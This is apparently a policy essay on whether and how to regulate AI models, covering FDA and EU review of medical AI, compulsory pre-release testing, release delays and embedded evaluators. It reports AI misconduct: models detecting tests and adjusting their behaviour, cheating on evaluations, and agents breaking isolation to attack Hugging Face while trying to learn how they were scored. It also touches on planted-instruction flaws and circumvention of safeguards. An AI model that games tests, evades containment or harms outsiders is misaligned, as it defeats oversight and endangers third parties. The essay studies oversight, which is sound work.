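Suppose the company in the example releases its model on day 30 as a general chatbot, and a medical software firm has built a tool on the same model that reads chest X-rays and drafts a report for a radiologist. The FDA gave two such products "breakthrough" status in 2026, which speeds up review but isn't an approval (Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes both).

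If the firm applies for 510(k) clearance on day 30, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the firm to answer its questions. The tool might go on sale around day 120. In the meantime, anyone can upload an X-ray to the chatbot and ask what is wrong. The chatbot needs no FDA review as long as its developer doesn't intend it for diagnosis. If the developer advertised it as a way to detect pneumonia, the FDA could treat it as a medical device too.

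| | X-ray tool | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Review before sale in the US | FDA | None |
| Review before sale in the EU | Notified body | Usually none by an outside body |
| What the reviewer sees of the model | The tool's test results, and whatever the model's developer shares; more in the EU from August 2028 | No product reviewer, though the AI Office can ask for the model's documentation |
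| After a significant model update | New review, unless an authorised plan covers the change | No new product review |

The FDA acknowledges in its August 2026 discussion paper that many generative AI devices rely on another company's model, with limited information about its training data or design. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to trace an error to the device itself.

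One of the paper's ideas is to let model developers give the FDA confidential "master files". A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a capsule maker telling the FDA, but not the drug company, how it makes its capsules. Filing would be voluntary, so the FDA might learn least about the most secretive developers.

The EU will go further and require a developer that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This also applies to general-purpose models under open-source licences. But the two parties settle the details by contract, and a small medical firm may have little power to negotiate with a frontier developer.

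If the developer improves the model on day 150, chatbot users can have the new version immediately. The medical firm has to either keep using the old version or test the new one, which may need another clearance. The firm may not control when it switches, because the developer could retire the old version. The FDA has asked for comments on this problem, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*.

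**When a chatbot becomes high-risk.** The Commission's draft guidelines could make some general chatbots high-risk under the AI Act. If a company presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't prevent this if the company advertised the chatbot for screening job applicants. DLA Piper thinks this amounts to a presumption of high-risk status that may be hard to avoid. But the guidelines aren't binding, and seven of the eight areas in Annex III require only a self-assessment.

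### Why approval by use is hard to extend to models

Reviewers who approve a product for a specific use know what it is supposed to do. If a tool is meant to find disease in chest X-rays, they can choose suitable patients, compare the tool with radiologists, and decide how many missed tumours are too many. A general model is harder to review this way because nobody can list all its tasks in advance, and an error rate that is harmless when it writes poems could be fatal when it controls a laboratory robot.

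The FDA has a milder version of this problem with single devices, because generative AI accepts open-ended questions and can answer the same question differently each time. In its paper, the FDA suggests assessing such devices somewhat like doctors, with tests of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by evidence from realistic clinical conditions. It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Assessing devices like doctors could work for a fairly broad medical tool because the medical profession already knows what a competent doctor should do, but a general model has no equivalent profession to set that standard.

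Approval based on a product's use also depends on someone applying for it. A hospital supplier will apply because it wants to sell its product lawfully, but a criminal who uses a chatbot to attack a hospital won't.

Others argue that regulating how AI is used is enough. They say a model does harm only when someone uses it, and that the regulators of medicine and transport understand those settings better than a general AI regulator would. Reviewing models as well, they argue, would make developers pay for tests that may have little to do with how customers use the models. Governor Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed California's SB 1047. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce similarly asks the FDA not to count software as a device unless it meets the legal definition.

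Supporters of this view can also answer the point about criminals by noting that hacking and making biological weapons are already crimes. Governments can control other steps toward a weapon too, for instance by requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders.

The argument is convincing for ordinary product errors. A medical reviewer is much more likely than a frontier model evaluator to notice that an X-ray tool misses tumours in older women. The argument is much weaker for cyberattacks, which may need only the model and a computer, leaving no later purchase for a regulator to control. It also fails when a model causes damage during testing. OpenAI's agents did this at Hugging Face, when no customer was using a product that a regulator could have reviewed.

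Regulating each use separately can also miss a flaw that many products share. If a model has a hidden flaw that makes it follow instructions planted in a document, the flaw could affect an X-ray tool, a recruitment system and a bank's chatbot built on it. Three regulators might each investigate part of the problem without knowing about the other investigations. A single test of the model could find the flaw earlier, and a master file would be one way to pass the result to the FDA.

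## Would compulsory testing catch the risks, and what would it cost?

Testing before release has found serious flaws that developers then fixed, and a law could require it of companies that refuse it or cut it short. But tests can't reliably show that a model will behave well once people use it, because the newest models often detect signs of a test and may then behave differently. The cost depends mostly on how many models officials examine and how long each examination takes. There is little evidence on delays. The best study attributes them far more to data protection law than to AI law, but it covers only the period before the EU could enforce its duty to test.

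### What companies decide for themselves

AISI warned Britain's prime minister in November that developers choose how much danger to accept in their own products, and that outsiders often can't check whether they stay within those limits, according to a summary in Inc. Russia's *Новости* (2026). AISI also said that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release.

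A dispute over Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 shows how much can depend on a company's judgement. In November 2026, Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for speeding up the company's own AI research. The blogger thezvi objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR had just estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly three times as fast. METR's estimate concerned a different internal model, so it doesn't settle the dispute, though thezvi considers the two models close in ability. Thezvi agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the next threshold for biological weapons but couldn't tell what test result would have reached it. A regulator could require a company to specify that result before testing.

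Companies can also rewrite their promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level before it had a model at the third. It released Claude 4 Opus at the third level in May 2025, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept that promise. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise, and that its current policy set ability thresholds for the fourth level. The company had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, but could make the change without anyone else's agreement.

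Voluntary testing has still produced good results. AISI found more than a dozen flaws in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before the release in 2025, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. CAISI had early access but attacked the released version, so a duty to finish such tests before launch might have exposed the flaws sooner.

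OpenAI wanted those flaws fixed, so it didn't need a legal order. Compulsion matters more when a company keeps testers out, or sees the same results they do but considers the risk acceptable. It could also help when a company withholds a new model from testers it usually supplies, as happened to AISI with Mythos 5.1 in September.

#### Weights that nobody can take back

A developer can repair or switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't retrieve copies of the weights once it has published them. Any test that could change the decision to publish therefore has to happen before publication.

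There may be little time for a compulsory test. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) records that the Chinese developer Moonshot began offering its Kimi K3 model on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. A regulator whose powers began with the first launch would have had seven working days to test the model before the weights were published. The EU's code of practice treats 20 as adequate for most evaluations.

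Stopping one company from publishing weights helps only until another publishes a comparable model. The same paper argues that DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 shortened any advantage that American companies could gain for several groups of users by withholding their weights. A national ban would therefore usually only delay access. The length of the delay would depend on the user, since some of these models run only on large servers. A few months' delay could still be valuable if hospitals and power companies used it to repair their systems.

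### What a pass would prove

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release tests, several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The models tested included an early version of Mythos 5.2. In 96% of the runs of one test, that model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

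That figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently in those runs. It may have noticed the test and acted as it would have anyway. cheema (2026) draws this distinction in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and cites a second measure, from Anthropic's own audits. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

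Compulsory tests could understate or overstate a model's risks. OpenAI acknowledged in December that models can recognise the patterns of a test and adjust their answers to score well. According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), it also found that models that reasoned more about how they were being judged followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. A test can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is.

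Suppose a statute allowed a release only if the model misbehaved in fewer than 1% of 1,000 test runs. A model that behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test, and suspected one in 96% of runs, could misbehave in 5% of the remaining 40 and still pass easily, with two failures on average, or 0.2% of the total. Running 10,000 tests would only measure the same misleading rate more precisely. Officials could count only the runs in which the model showed no suspicion, but 40 is a small sample. A model that misbehaved in 1% of such runs would have about a two-in-three chance of completing all 40 without a failure.

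This problem affects tests of ability less. If a helpful-only version of a model gives correct instructions for making nerve gas, it has the knowledge, whatever it suspects about the person asking. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge or may be deliberately underperforming. A test that finds a dangerous ability is therefore usually stronger evidence than one that finds none, and a law could let officials delay a release in the first case without treating the second as proof of safety.

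Officials would still have to check the bad results. AISI has caught models cheating in its tests, and a model that cheats can score highly without having the skill the test is supposed to measure.

#### How quickly a pass mark goes out of date

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest cyber test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. A model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". If Parliament had written this test into an Act, it would have had to amend the Act almost immediately.

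Safeguards are easier to measure, but a pass mark is still hard to choose. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, though the testers still succeeded against every system. A law requiring unbreakable safeguards would have blocked all of those models, and a law requiring safeguards to hold for a set time, such as ten hours, would need a reason for choosing that threshold.

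It makes more sense for a statute to name a body that chooses the tests and updates them as models improve. The EU comes close by requiring evaluations that reflect "the state of the art". China puts its pass marks in a technical standard, which officials can revise without a new law.

Tests can give officials reasons to stop a release, but whichever tests they choose, a pass can't yet give them much assurance about the most capable models. AISI told the prime minister that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

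### When the test itself does the damage

Compulsory testing can also come too late, because a model can harm outsiders during the tests. The clearest example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated it on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

On 8 July, OpenAI started a hacking evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, often because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks.

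OpenAI was running the kind of internal evaluation that a duty to test would encourage. A rule on how companies contain a model during tests might have prevented the attack, but a rule that applied on release day would not have, because at least one of the models was internal and the agents were not serving customers.

Government laboratories can make similar mistakes. In AISI's July cyber exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did then. AISI (2026) says the incident was serious but caused no real-world harm. It also says it has since improved its containment and monitoring.

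Compulsory testing would probably mean more of these exercises, often on models with their safeguards removed. Legislators who required the tests would need to set security rules for whoever ran them, including the state, and might want to provide for investigations afterwards. METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months and would need deep access, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An investigation like that would be hard to fit into the month before a launch.

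### Does regulation delay releases?

The main economic objection to compulsory testing is that people would get new models late or not at all. The most detailed evidence on this is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. The paper covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares release dates in the EU and the UK with those in the United States, and gives the most likely reason for each difference, judged from public sources.

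| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, relative to the US | 11% | 7% |
| The same for Meta alone | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay in getting the top-ranked model | 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |

The researchers found 68 delays and non-releases. They tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other factors, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The total seems to combine the two markets, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26. A model that was late in both therefore probably counts twice.

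#### Can anyone show that regulation was the cause?

The study shows that regulation probably caused many of the delays, but it can't prove this because nobody can observe when a company would have released the same model without the rules. The researchers also had to infer motives from public sources, and a company that isn't ready to launch may prefer to blame a regulator.

Some patterns support the researchers' conclusion. Products that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face greater barriers than text products, as we'd expect if concerns about personal data were a cause. The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, but the barriers were greater in the EU, where regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If those differences explain the greater barriers, clear guidance could prevent some delays without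 weakening the law.

Most of this concerns data protection, not safety testing. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not enforce any of them until August 2026, so the study can't show that compulsory testing is harmless. It also measures delays relative to the United States, so it would record no delay if a company postponed a launch worldwide to finish tests for the EU.

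Delays became less common over time. GovAI found no case in the first five months of 2026 in which a company released a model to the American public but delayed or withheld it in the EU or the UK, although several models went only to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than regulation.

A hold of 20 working days lasts about four weeks, less than half the time that Europeans waited for the web version of Claude 3 Opus. It would not necessarily delay a launch by that long. If a company already uses a model internally for months before release, the law could let officials start testing during that period, while the company prepares its launch. The delay would be longest if the law gave officials access only once the model was finished and set no deadline for their tests.

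### Losing access and losing secrets

The British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, fears that strict rules would make the country lose access to new models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a GovAI chapter on British AI policy, accepts that overly strict British rules could deny people the technology without making the world much safer, but warns that doing nothing would leave the country with few tools to protect itself. It recommends following the EU's requirements and existing international commitments, which would spare companies most of the extra work.

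Developers also worry about trade secrets. To judge a risk, testers can need information that a company considers crucial intellectual property, and this has led to disputes and redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Companies fear, too, that testers could take what they learn to a rival.

In a pilot OpenAI ran between 21 July and 11 August, two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher. The researchers worked under escort on devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A regulator could work under similar conditions, but it would need to make sure the company couldn't watch the tests.

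The worry about secrets is more justified when a law requires companies to hand over copies of their models. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the US Energy Department demand model weights. The Straits Times reported in December that attackers using AI had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, which is a good reason for caution about the bill.

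### What outside testers get by contract

Companies have started inviting testers in without waiting for a law to require it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI promised independent evaluations in the White House accord, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let in "embedded" assessors, who work inside the company for a long period.

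Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had company computers, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic employees can talk to them as they would to colleagues. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic believes that evaluators of the most advanced models need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. METR is the only evaluator at the highest of the company's three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

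OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and each has a different job, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*:

- Apollo Research asks whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR examines alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
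- Transluce looks for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it finds.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms at length. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic and with what a legislature could require.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | What a statute could add |
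|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tester | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo | A regulator could appoint the tester |
| Access | Broad, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | A minimum for every developer, with the version and number of days fixed in advance |
| Talking to staff | Much as a colleague would | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | Private interviews, with legal protection for employees |
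| Publishing | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly | Two reports; OpenAI can seek redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | An unredacted copy for the regulator |
| A dangerous finding | METR can publish it | Apollo can publish it | A regulator could delay the release |

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

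Critics say OpenAI has fallen short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams, and that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI answered that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

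Anthropic's terms are much better on publication, and they may give METR more access than the Illinois law will give its auditors. Anthropic compares METR's team with the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. But METR depends on Anthropic's invitation, whereas bank examiners work for the state and stay even if the bank dislikes their findings.

That dependence can affect what testers write. In their report on Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues disclose that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for disclosing the problem. Investigators who can't lose access have less reason to soften their reports. One reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* wanted Congress to consider compulsory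 investigations after sufficiently serious incidents, with access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

A statute could also make things worse if companies gave testers only the access it required. Anthropic, for instance, could cut METR's access back to that minimum.

### Who has the people to do it?

A government can give itself the power to test in a single vote, but building a staff of testers takes years. The EU's unit for the most advanced models had 36 people when its powers began. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He noted that large banks get teams of examiners with decades of established practice behind them.

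GovAI's sample gives a rough idea of the workload. Four companies made 375 releases in eight years, or about 47 a year. A team that spent 20 working days on each model would get through about 12 a year, so a regulator would need about four teams to examine every release. A compute threshold would exclude many of those models, but other companies also build frontier models, and every important update might need to be tested again.

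Computing power is expensive too. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's researchers used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. At that rate, the $10 million a year that CAISI reportedly receives would pay for about 25 such investigations, with nothing left for salaries. A statute could require developers to supply the computing power or, as New York will, charge them for the regulator's costs. Either would be better than having testers rely on companies to donate access.

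AI can do some of the testing work, but not yet well enough to replace experts. Wijk and colleagues had more than 1,000 very long transcripts and gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Greenblatt said the agents' analyses often missed key details or were wrong, Mother Jones reported.

Governments also compete with AI companies for the same few specialists. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that AISI succeeded because of early political support, freedom to operate, funding and the ability to attract top talent. Bradley has since left to found an AI start-up. A regulator that couldn't hire enough people could pay METR or Apollo to do the testing, but both already work inside companies they would be checking.
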